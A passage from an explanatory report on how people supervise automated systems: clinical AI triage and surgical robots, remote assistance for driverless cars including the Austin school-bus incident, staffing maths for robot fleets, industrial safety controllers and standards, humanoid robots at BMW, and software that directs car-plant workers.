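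In that study, ChestLink would have cleared 130 scans by itself, and 10 of them were abnormal, one critically so. That is one in 13, even though the system detects 99.1% of abnormal scans, because 72% of the patients in these hospitals had abnormal scans. With the same accuracy in a clinic where only 10% of scans were abnormal, about one in 280 cleared scans would be abnormal. A hospital should therefore check a sample of the scans that the AI clears among its own patients, since accuracy figures from elsewhere don't show how many of those will be abnormal.

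The radiologists' original reports had identified 72% of the abnormal scans, so sending every scan to a radiologist would not have reduced misses. ChestLink missed fewer because it was extremely cautious. It would also have sent radiologists 72% of the normal scans, sparing them only about 8% of all the scans in the study.

### Robots that perform surgical steps

A surgeon can't undo a cut the way a doctor can stop a prescription. Liu and Liu (2026) therefore argue in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* that a machine's authority to act on a patient's body should depend on both its skill and whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for the damage, and keep the harm within limits. Their framework has not yet been tested in practice.

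Some robots already perform parts of operations on patients by themselves. AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate. The surgeon uses an ultrasound image to mark the tissue to be removed, and the robot then removes it with a jet of water. The surgeon watches on ultrasound while holding down a foot pedal, and releasing the pedal stops the jet. TSolution One cuts bone for a joint replacement, following a plan the surgeon has approved, and the surgeon can halt it with a button.

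In both cases, the surgeon is in the loop before the cutting starts and on the loop during it. This works because the robot follows a fixed plan in a small area and the surgeon can see when it departs from that plan. Stopping the robot limits further damage but can't restore tissue it has already removed, so checking the plan matters more than the stop control.

Robots that must decide what to do as tissue moves are more experimental. In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues reported that their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot had stitched together the intestines of live pigs. The operator chose between plans the robot generated, and the robot then did the stitching, sometimes with small corrections. In 2025, Kim and colleagues described SRT-H, a robot that learned from recordings of surgeons. It completed the 17 steps for clipping and cutting the duct and artery on eight pig gallbladders without a person's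 help. A supervisor could also give it spoken corrections, such as telling it to move an arm to the left.

The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and the robot was slower than an expert surgeon. The order of the steps suggests that supervision would be most useful just before the robot cuts, because a surgeon can still correct a badly placed clip, but a stop button can't undo a cut to the wrong duct. Requiring approval at that point would protect the patient better than having someone watch the whole operation, ready to stop the robot.

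Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023 and found that few had much autonomy. They placed 86% at the lowest level, where the surgeon stays in control and the robot assists. Only 6% reached the third of five levels, where the robot can plan and carry out a task under supervision. The FDA recognised two of the 49 as using machine learning.

### Oversight after launch

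An AI system that is safe when a hospital introduces it may become unsafe as patients, equipment and treatments change. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch.

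This does not prove that oversight ended in all 12 places, although Yesil's title suggests it did. A study may leave out routine meetings or complaints procedures, and 12 studies cover only a small share of the AI in use. But if researchers don't describe how clinicians monitored the AI, other hospitals can't copy the arrangement or find out whether it worked. As a remedy, the review proposes a six-point checklist covering a system from design to maintenance.

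Hospitals also have little evidence to help them choose a monitoring method. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the research on specific methods as "sparse and heterogeneous".

Utah's draft law would make hospitals record which version of each AI tool they run, which patients they use it on, who must review its output and who is told about failures. This would make someone responsible for responding to a decline in accuracy, though it would not detect the decline. Before using a predictive tool, hospitals would also have to find out how it was built and how well it performs. From 28 December, a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose this information, so hospitals may have to get it directly from the companies.

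## How driverless cars and mobile robots are supervised

Utah's prescription pilot programs set out in advance which cases a doctor will see, whereas a driverless car's requests for help mostly determine which cases a human sees. The car contacts a person on call when its software can't interpret something it encounters.

### A question from the car

In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle or robot, which keeps control of its own movement. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies how they use it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes the system for driverless trucks. The robotaxi company Motional gave the clearest account of the steps:

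1. The car meets something unclear, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, and stops or slows down.
2. It sends a request to the assistance centre, with information about the scene and a proposed plan.
3. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
4. The software checks the surroundings again before the car moves. If something is in the way, the car stays where it is, whatever the agent advised.
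5. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car remains stopped and the company may send someone to it.

The kind of help that driverless cars request varies by company. Waymo's cars often request a fact, such as whether a junction is clear. May Mobility's cars request an agent's approval for a manoeuvre outside their normal permitted behaviour, which is closer to having a human in the loop.

If nobody answers, an Aurora truck is supposed to make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway. The companies therefore say their vehicles can drive safely without the agents. This claim is more convincing for a truck that can leave the road than for a taxi in city traffic, where stopping can also be dangerous. In March 2026, for example, a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin.

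Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty in February 2026, or one for about every 43 cars, and its fleet drove more than four million miles a week. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A specialist team in the United States handles crashes and other incidents.

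The ratio may have changed since then. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October. If 70 agents were still on duty, there would be 57 to 64 cars per agent, but Waymo may have hired more people.

### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla told Markey in a letter dated 26 March that its remote operators could take direct control of a car as a last resort. TechSpot reports that they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. The car's software must also grant them access. Gizmodo reports that the operators work in Austin and Palo Alto, and quotes Tesla as saying that they can "promptly move a vehicle that may be in a compromising position".

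Waymo's agents only advise, although its specialist incident team can also move a stopped car. Tesla differs mainly in letting its operators steer the car themselves, which makes signal delay much more important. An operator reacts to video that is slightly old, and the command takes time to travel back. With a total delay of 300 milliseconds, a car at 10 miles an hour moves about 1.3 metres before it responds, compared with about 4 metres at 30. Remote driving is therefore useful for rescuing a stranded car, but not for stopping one that is driving badly at speed.

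Tesla launched its Austin service in mid-2025 with human supervisors in the front seats, who were on the loop. In January 2026 it began offering rides without them in "a few" vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). By August, a volunteer tracking project had logged 170 rides over two weeks in 54 cars, all without a supervisor on board. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* also describes a passenger's video of one car driving through a line of plastic bollards. A supervisor in the front seat might have stopped the car, but a remote operator who can take over only at walking pace or slower probably couldn't have.

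In September, Tesla introduced a taxi in Austin with no steering wheel or brake pedal, as AP's *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose ‘no control’ fears* (2026) reports. A supervisor sitting in the car could not use a wheel or brake pedal to take over.

### The school bus in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule. Waymo attributed the problem to a software change in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A car would stop or slow for the bus, then move out of the way because its software calculated that it might be blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars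 by 17 November.

Austin's school district counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. On 24 November, Topka (2025) emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf to ask whether it would do so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Seven weeks later, a Waymo car was on the road in Austin at 7.55 a.m. on a school day.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of the 12 January 2026 incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A westbound school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo car had no one in it. It came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

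Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

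The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent the right question to an agent who should have been able to answer it. Its software then accepted the agent's wrong answer, although Waymo says the software can reject an agent's advice. The account does not give the software's own estimate of whether the signals were active, so it is unclear how much evidence the software had against the agent's answer.

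The agent made a factual mistake, but the NTSB had not established why. The picture could have been poor, the agent could have misread it, or the way the question was displayed could have encouraged a quick reply. Signal delay is unlikely to explain the mistake, because the stop arms were out before and after the agent answered. The agent was in Michigan, so this case is not evidence that overseas agents give worse answers.

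Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. A human driver might not have waited either, and one incident is not enough to tell whether Waymo's cars pass school buses more or less often than people do.

Waymo was responsible for the arrangement that let the agent's one mistaken answer send the car past the bus. The company could require both the software and the agent to judge that the signals are off before the car moves. As an invented example, suppose each wrongly judges active signals to be off in 2% of cases. The car would pass illegally in 1 in 50 cases if the agent's answer decides, but in only 1 in 2,500 if both must agree and their errors are independent. The real benefit would be smaller because a scene that confuses the software may also confuse the agent. The car would also sometimes wait needlessly behind buses whose signals are off, but this is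 minor compared with the risk of hitting a child.

Letting a car reject advice also protects against some errors much better than others. It helps in Motional's example, an object in the car's path, because the software can detect the object itself. But when a car requests help interpreting a signal, its software is already unsure what the signal means, so it has little basis for rejecting the reply.

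### Incidents after the software update

The November 2025 update stopped cars from moving off just because they seemed to be blocking the bus. It could not prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer, so the January incident alone does not show that the update failed.

NHTSA is investigating whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

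Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if it worked fairly well, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. If there were ten incidents a month for two months and then three a month for ten months, 30 of the 50 would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. These figures are invented because NHTSA has not published the real total. To judge the update, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus and the number of incidents in which an agent had given advice.

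### What the companies told Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, summarises the seven companies' replies. None of them disclosed how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that companies measure this differently, so the numbers could mislead. That is a fair concern about comparisons, since a cautious car may request help more often than a reckless one, but it is not a reason for a company to withhold its own figure, which it could publish with a definition.

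Motional instead disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they need help less often overall.

Waymo's published figures give only a loose upper limit on how much help its agents give the cars. With 70 agents on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. That leaves at most about 1 minute 45 seconds of an agent's time per ride, enough for several short questions on every trip. But the agents may spend much of that time waiting, in which case most rides involve no questions.

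The companies disclosed more about signal delays. One-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional for signals from the car to the agent, with Waymo's figures in between. Some worst-case delays were longer, including 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, although Tesla is the only one of the companies whose staff can drive the cars remotely.

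Markey's office treats these differences as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no one has found a comparable limit for remote assistance. Such a delay matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice, because the agent will probably need several seconds to look at the scene.

The more useful figure is how long a car waits before a person starts to deal with its request. Markey asked the companies for this, but most of the delays they gave cover only the time a signal takes to travel. A company could therefore report a delay of 150 milliseconds even if the car had waited ten minutes for a free agent.

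The report also found that about half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need a local driving licence, not an American one. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. He also plans a bill that would set standards for agents' location, qualifications and signal delays, and his office says it would include "robust reporting requirements". Reports on the number of requests and the waiting times would be the most useful for judging whether a company has enough agents.

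### How many machines one person can serve

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can serve the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot works by itself between requests, *T*, and how much of the person's time each request takes, *S*. A robot goes through a cycle of length *T + S* and needs the person for *S* of it. One person can therefore serve at most

*(T + S) ÷ S = T ÷ S + 1*

robots. If a car drives for 59 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, the fan-out is 60. Halving the time per request has almost the same effect as doubling the time between requests, so a clearer screen for the agent can be worth as much as better driving software.

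This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the person never rests and that each request arrives just as the last one ends. Real requests sometimes overlap, so some cars have to wait. A large team handles this better than one person, because in a large fleet the number of cars needing help at once is unlikely to rise far above its usual level by chance.

In February, Waymo had 3,000 cars and 70 agents on duty. To illustrate with invented request times, suppose each car makes a one-minute request after every 59 minutes of driving. These requests would keep 50 agents busy on average, and if they were independent, all 70 agents would be busy less than 1% of the time. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 4,500 cars would need 75 agents just to keep up, so Waymo would have to hire more people or reduce how often its cars request help.

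### When every car asks at once

A power cut across a city makes the requests arrive together. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 cars are in that city, and each one, after three minutes of driving, reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out and sends a question about it. The other 2,400 cars still keep 40 agents busy, which leaves 30 agents for the 600 cars in the city.

| Invented example | Ordinary day | Power cut |
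|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 59 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Agent's time per request | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Cars one agent can serve | 60 | 4 |
| Agents needed for 600 cars | 10 | 150 |

The 30 agents can answer 30 questions a minute, so each of the 600 cars gets an answer only once every 20 minutes. In that time, a car drives for three minutes, spends one with an agent and waits for the other 16. At any moment, about 480 cars, or four-fifths of the city's fleet, are standing at junctions, which will probably delay other cars as well. This happens even though the agents are no slower or less accurate than before.

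Waymo faced a real case of this problem during the San Francisco power cut. Hiring for such a day would be expensive, because in this example the company would need 120 extra agents with little to do the rest of the year.

Fewer agents are needed if one human decision covers many cars, as Waymo can now arrange by marking a blacked-out district. If the cars in the example then sent requests at only one dark junction in ten, they would drive for 30 minutes between requests. One agent could serve 31 cars, and twenty agents would be enough. But a mistake in marking the district would affect every car in it, whereas a wrong answer to a single request affects only one car.

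### Two people and twelve robots

Robot arms that fold towels or pack boxes also need human help, and researchers have tried several ways for a few people to supervise many of them. The robots in these experiments use AI models that turn camera images into movements. People correct the robots both to finish the task and to produce examples for further training. The results come from laboratories rather than ordinary production.

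In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people with different jobs supervise twelve robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, signals when one needs help and puts objects back in place. A teleoperator stays at a control station and takes over robots through a virtual-reality link. An AI model also predicts when a robot needs help, and either the model or the floor operator can start a takeover.

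This division combines on-the-loop supervision by the floor operator, who can notice a failure that the model misses, with on-call supervision by the teleoperator. By the fan-out formula, one teleoperator can keep up with twelve robots only if each robot works unaided for at least eleven times as long as a takeover lasts. If takeovers last 30 seconds, each robot must work unaided for at least five and a half minutes between them.

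After training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four tasks. Those rates would be far too low for a robotaxi, but a failure here usually means someone has to put an object back on a table. This is one reason two people can manage twelve robots despite frequent failures.

### A detector that calls for help

In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), software monitors the robots instead of a person. It continuously compares what each robot is doing with recordings of people performing the same task correctly. If a robot's run differs too much from even the closest recording, the software raises an alarm and adds a request for help to a queue. The first free operator takes over the robot that has waited longest. The robot can also return to an earlier position while a person tidies up, for instance after it has knocked over a cup of marbles.

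The detector was nearly 95% accurate on average across four tasks, including hanging up a mug and folding a towel. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. If both shares are 95% and 100 of 1,000 runs fail, the detector catches 95 failures, misses five and raises 45 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms are false.

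As robots improve, a larger share of the detector's calls are unnecessary. If only ten of 1,000 runs fail, the detector catches nine or ten of those failures but still raises about 50 false alarms, so five calls in six are unnecessary. Failures have fallen by 90%, but calls have fallen only from 140 to about 59. To let one person serve many more robots, engineers have to improve the detector along with the robots.

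The operator sees only the cases that the detector flags, so nobody looks at the five failures in the first example that set off no alarm. That is tolerable when the failure is a badly folded towel, but a robot that can injure someone needs a separate safeguard, such as a safety controller, that does not depend on the detector or on an operator being available.

### Faults across 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) further reduces the human role in a fleet of up to 96 robots. After initially training the robots, people no longer demonstrate or correct movements, and only record whether each attempt succeeded and set up the next one. The robots pool their recordings, and the software uses failures to identify the successful movements it should practise most. On a phone-packing task, this method raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%.

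During the run with 96 robots, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot. Faults lasted around 27 minutes each and took up only 1.3% of total robot time. The system restarted the software for a failed robot while the others carried on. In the power cut, by contrast, hundreds of cars had the same problem at once. A faulty update to the policy that all the robots share could also affect many of them together.

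### When to step in

A person who watches a robot also has to judge whether it will recover by itself. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to solve the problem.

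Experienced operators may be able to supervise more robots because they wait longer before stepping in, which leaves them attention that another robot might need. But only five participants counted as experienced, and each supervised one robot at a time. Waiting is also sensible only where a failure does little harm, as when a robot is stuck in a tunnel for ten seconds. A supervisor in a moving car may have to act in less than a second.

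### Watching the driver

A driver who uses partly automated software has a harder job than a remote agent in one respect, because she has to watch the road continuously even though she may rarely need to act. Tesla sells private cars with software called "Full Self-Driving" that still requires constant human supervision, as Senator Markey's office points out. Bainbridge thought people could watch an uneventful display for only about half an hour, and many drives last longer than that.

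Carmakers use a second system to monitor the driver while she supervises the automated driving. In a typical driver-monitoring system, a small infrared camera films her face, and software estimates where her head and eyes are pointing and whether her eyelids are closing. If she looks away for too long, the car shows a warning and then sounds an alarm. Some cars then slow down or stop her from using the automated driving for a while.

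AI is fairly well suited to checking whether a driver is watching the road, because the question is narrow and a false alarm distracts her only for a moment. But it can warn her only after she has looked away, and at 70 miles an hour a car travels more than 90 metres in three seconds. The camera also measures only where she is looking, so it can miss inattention when she faces the road but is thinking about something else. Older systems that sense only her hands on the wheel provide even less information about her attention.

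The companies mostly rely on breaks and managers to deal with fatigue among remote agents. May Mobility gives its agents ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, records their screens and has managers observe them during shifts. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks and can report that they are too tired to continue.

A camera might detect that an agent is falling asleep, but not that an alert agent has given a wrong answer about a school bus. Companies could check for such errors by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' real requests and counting the wrong answers.

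## Who supervises whom in factories

In a car plant, people supervise robots and software supervises people, often on the same assembly line. Safety controllers supervise both the people and the robots. They can stop a machine whoever is operating it, and neither the operator nor the robot's AI is supposed to be able to override them.

### Safety controllers

A light curtain is a row of invisible beams across the opening of a robot's work area. If a hand or leg breaks a beam, the controller stops the robot. Speed and separation monitoring needs no fixed boundary. As the American standards institute NIST describes it, sensors track how close people are, and the controller limits the robot's speed and keeps it far enough away to prevent contact. An emergency stop is a button that anyone nearby can press.

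The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, gives stop commands priority over start commands and requires the emergency stop to work in every operating mode. After someone releases the button, the machine must stay still until it gets a new start command. The Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, which makes sense because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button first.

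The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, came out in a new edition in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of a robot standards committee, lists the default reliability for several safety functions. These three are mandatory:

| Safety function | What it does | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all dangerous functions when someone presses the button | c |
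| Protective stop | Stops dangerous functions when a device such as a light curtain detects a person | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres a second | d |

Performance levels run from a, the least reliable, to e. At level d, a safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and at level c fewer than three. The emergency stop can be level c because other safeguards should usually have stopped the robot already.

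The 2011 edition required level d for every function. Designers can now use the default for each function or justify a different level with a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only level b. The standard also requires an ordinary stop control, partly so that workers don't use the emergency stop for routine tasks such as ending a shift.

Some robots work beside people without a fence, and their controllers allow contact but limit its force and pressure. The safety standard for these robots treats clamping a hand against a table differently from pushing an arm aside, because a trapped person can't move away.

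### Working out a safe distance

With speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, a study of a robot arm that shares its workspace with people, calculates the minimum distance as

*S = (r + h) × t + (r ÷ 2 + h) × b + C + Z*

Here *r* is the robot's speed towards the person and *h* is the person's speed towards the robot. The sensor and controller take time *t* to react, and the robot then takes time *b* to brake. The formula uses half of *r* for the braking time because a robot that slows steadily to a stop averages half its original speed. *C* allows for the person's reach, and *Z* for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

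For *h*, designers can use the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres a second given in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. The other numbers in this example are invented. The robot moves at 1 metre a second, the sensor and controller react in 0.2 seconds, and the robot brakes in 0.4 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Both move while the system reacts | (1 + 1.6) × 0.2 | 0.52 |
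| The robot brakes while the person keeps walking | (0.5 + 1.6) × 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Allowance for reach | | 0.20 |
| Allowance for measurement errors | | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.66 |

If a person comes closer than 1.66 metres, the robot must already be slowing down or stopping. When the robot moves at 250 millimetres a second and takes 0.1 seconds to brake, this distance falls to 0.84 metres. A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working with that person much closer.

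The same formula shows why a human supervisor can't do the job of stopping the robot. If a colleague took one second to notice the danger and press a button, the safe distance would grow by 2.6 metres, to 4.26 metres.

### Keeping the learning system separate

A robot's AI can decide how to pick up a part, but the safety controller should be able to stop the robot even when the AI is wrong. The controller therefore needs its own way to detect danger and stop the motors. If it relied on the AI to detect people nearby, one mistake by the AI could both send the robot towards a person and prevent the controller from stopping it.

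The controller's reliability is easier to establish because the controller is simple. Engineers know how often a light curtain's components fail, and they can design it so that a fault stops the robot. A neural network can fail to recognise a person even when all its hardware works. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, engineers would need to run it for about three million hours without such a failure. The test would take 1,000 robots about four months of running day and night, and engineers might have to repeat it after retraining the network.

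The software's speed is also harder to guarantee. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that safety standards require designers to use the longest time the software might take, not the average. If a vision system usually finds a person in 0.05 seconds but sometimes needs 0.5, planning for the slower time adds 1.17 metres to the distance in the example above.

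The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change those limits in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine that learns must also stay within its defined task and area of movement. The Regulation allows machine learning in a safety function, but an outside body must take part in assessing it.

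Simple controllers can stop a robot unnecessarily. A light curtain may stop it for a falling box just as it would for a hand, and workers who lose time to these stops may be tempted to bypass the curtain. AI can help by slowing the robot before anyone gets too close, which is the main aim of the deep-learning framework. A separate controller can then enforce the fixed limit if the AI fails.

### BMW's humanoid robot in Spartanburg

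People still have to supervise how well a robot does its work, because a safety controller can't detect whether a part is in the right place. In 2025, BMW tested a humanoid robot, Figure AI's Figure 02, in the body shop of its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding.

*BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, a company press release by Torka, reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and helped to build more than 30,000 cars in ten months. It moved over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or about 72 an hour. Ten months of such shifts would come to about 2,150 hours. The release doesn't explain the difference, but the robot either operated for less than 60% of that time or began full shifts only partway through.

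BMW says the robot could position parts with millimetre precision, but doesn't say how often it failed. The release also omits how often people had to intervene, who they were, how many of them watched the robot and whether a fence separated it from other workers. Without this information, no outsider can work out how many such robots one person could serve.

The robot would handle about 720 parts in a ten-hour shift. If it misplaced 1% of them, someone would have to correct about seven parts a shift. At 0.1%, that person would make less than one correction a shift and could probably look after many more robots.

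The release gives more detail about supervision before a robot starts work. BMW first assesses the technology on paper, then tests it in the manufacturer's laboratory on real tasks from its own plants. It then runs a short trial in a plant, followed by a longer pilot. In Spartanburg, the company involved its IT, workplace safety, production and logistics staff early on. BMW concludes that humanoid robots can do such work safely, but gives no figures for injuries, near misses or emergency stops.

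### The Leipzig pilot

BMW is testing AEON, a humanoid robot from the technology company Hexagon, in Leipzig. The robot moves on wheels and can use different grippers and scanning tools. After a first trial in December 2025, the pilot phase began in June 2026 in battery assembly and component production, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). Freie Presse's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) reports that BMW is already preparing for wider use.

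BMW's release on the Leipzig plan sets no target for accuracy or limit on how often people may have to intervene, so it is hard to judge what would count as success. AEON is supposed to do several kinds of work, and a single average across them could also hide a task at which it often needs help.

BMW and Figure are also considering further jobs for a newer robot, Figure 03. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) shows the robot handling a component in one of BMW's logistics areas.

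### Robots that can fall over

A stop normally ends by cutting power to the robot's motors. A robot arm bolted to the floor then stays in place, but a walking robot that needs power to balance may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

The existing standards don't cover self-balancing robots that move around factories. BSI, the British standards body, says ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and another standard for mobile robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

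A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. ISO, the international standards organisation, lists it as a committee draft at the consultation stage. It still faces a wider vote, and possibly a final one, before publication. The draft covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part will cover how to integrate these robots into a workplace.

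The draft standard can apply to robots on wheels, so whether it covers AEON depends on whether AEON can stay upright without power. There is no finished standard for how a walking robot should stop, but manufacturers must still assess the robot's risks before selling it in Europe.

Companies may start selling humanoid robots before there is a safety standard for them. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects the robots to start working outside safety cages within 18 months and describes the rules as far from ready. In August, China published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

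### Cameras that check assembly

BMW has used AI in series production since 2018. Hemmerle describes cameras that compare each picture with hundreds of others within milliseconds to check whether every part is on the car and in the right place. Ford uses smartphone cameras for similar checks.

These cameras inspect the car, but a fault may also be evidence about the worker who assembled it. If the plant knows who was at the station, managers can use the record of the fault to fix a loose connector, retrain the worker or rank her against her colleagues. She therefore has reason to care who can see the record and how they may use it.

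### Software that assigns the work

*Risks and opportunities of AI-based worker management systems*, a 2024 case study commissioned by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes a Belgian car plant that collects such records on a large scale. The researcher made ten visits, held 17 interviews and spoke informally with workers, managers, safety staff and union representatives. The study focuses on the last stages of assembly, where the plant uses this software most.

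The plant employs about 7,000 people and completes a car roughly every 60 seconds. Its software helps to set the pace and direct the work:

1. Before production starts, planners divide each job into movements, such as taking a step or picking up a part. The software gives each movement a time in units of 36 milliseconds.
2. It adds these up to calculate the workload at each workstation. Managers can set the load below, at or above 100% of capacity, and the software warns them when it nears a critical level.
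3. During the shift, workers log in at their station. Lights or a voice in a headset tell some of them which part to pick up next, and connected tools record what they do.
4. If a part is missing or a task is late, a worker or the software raises an alert. The team leader has to solve the problem quickly, or the software notifies her supervisor, then more senior managers and eventually the chief executive.

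The study uses the term "AI-based" broadly. Many of these functions, including the alerts, follow rules that people set in advance. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when software directs work than about AI that learns how to direct it.

### Autonomy, stress and safety

Assembly workers had little or no autonomy, because the software prescribed their movements and the order in which they made them. Drivers who delivered parts could choose which task to do first unless the software marked one as urgent. Team leaders had more freedom, but the software put the most pressure on them. At calm workstations, the alerts gave team leaders a better overview and more control. At other workstations, several problems could arise at once, or a faulty sensor could keep raising alerts that someone had to deal with.

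Most workers interviewed reported no stress symptoms outside work, but one who took instructions through a headset had heard the voice after work and slept badly at first. A team leader had also lost sleep over problems at a previous workstation, partly because of the software, and felt sorry for the person who had taken over there. Headset users could become frustrated when background noise stopped the software from recognising their answers, because they couldn't finish the task and lost time.

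The effect on safety is unclear, because the study gives no accident rates from before and after the plant introduced the software. Workers said the lights and voice prompts helped them avoid mistakes. Some team leaders and managers thought that workers who relied too much on the prompts stopped paying attention, which could lead to mistakes or even accidents.

It does identify a weakness in how the software calculates workload. The software uses times for a hypothetical average worker, so a load that looks reasonable may be too much for someone older, shorter or less strong. The plant didn't systematically monitor this effect. Managers weighing production against workers' wellbeing also find long-term health problems harder to measure than immediate dangers.

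The software can protect workers' skills, though. It warns team leaders when someone is about to go too long without working at a particular station, so they can assign her there for practice. A hospital could use a similar warning for doctors who have gone too long without reading scans unaided.

### Management's case and workers' objections

Managers argue that the plant needs precise timing to stay competitive, because a small delay at one station can hold up the whole line. Production rose by almost a third over two decades, though the study can't show how much of this came from the software. The company says it uses the data mainly to find and solve quality problems and doesn't want to use it as a "stick" against workers. It has practical reasons to avoid doing so, since it has invested in training them and replacements are scarce.

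None of the assembly workers interviewed seemed to mind the data collection. Some welcomed it as an objective measure of their work and a guide to doing it. The unions, which management consults before introducing new technology, largely accepted it as necessary in a competitive industry. Workers at some of the group's other plants were less accepting.

However, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the system does no harm. People who had left or were on sick leave couldn't take part in the study, and they may have had the strongest objections. The plant reportedly had many long-term absences, but medical confidentiality prevented the company from learning why. Workers may also not have known how much data the system collected or how managers could misuse it. Agency workers, about a tenth of the workforce, had different arrangements for representation and consultation.

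The promise not to use the data against workers also depends on the managers who made it. If replacement workers became easier to find, or new managers took over, the company could use the same records to support dismissals without changing the software.

### Stopping an act and directing the work

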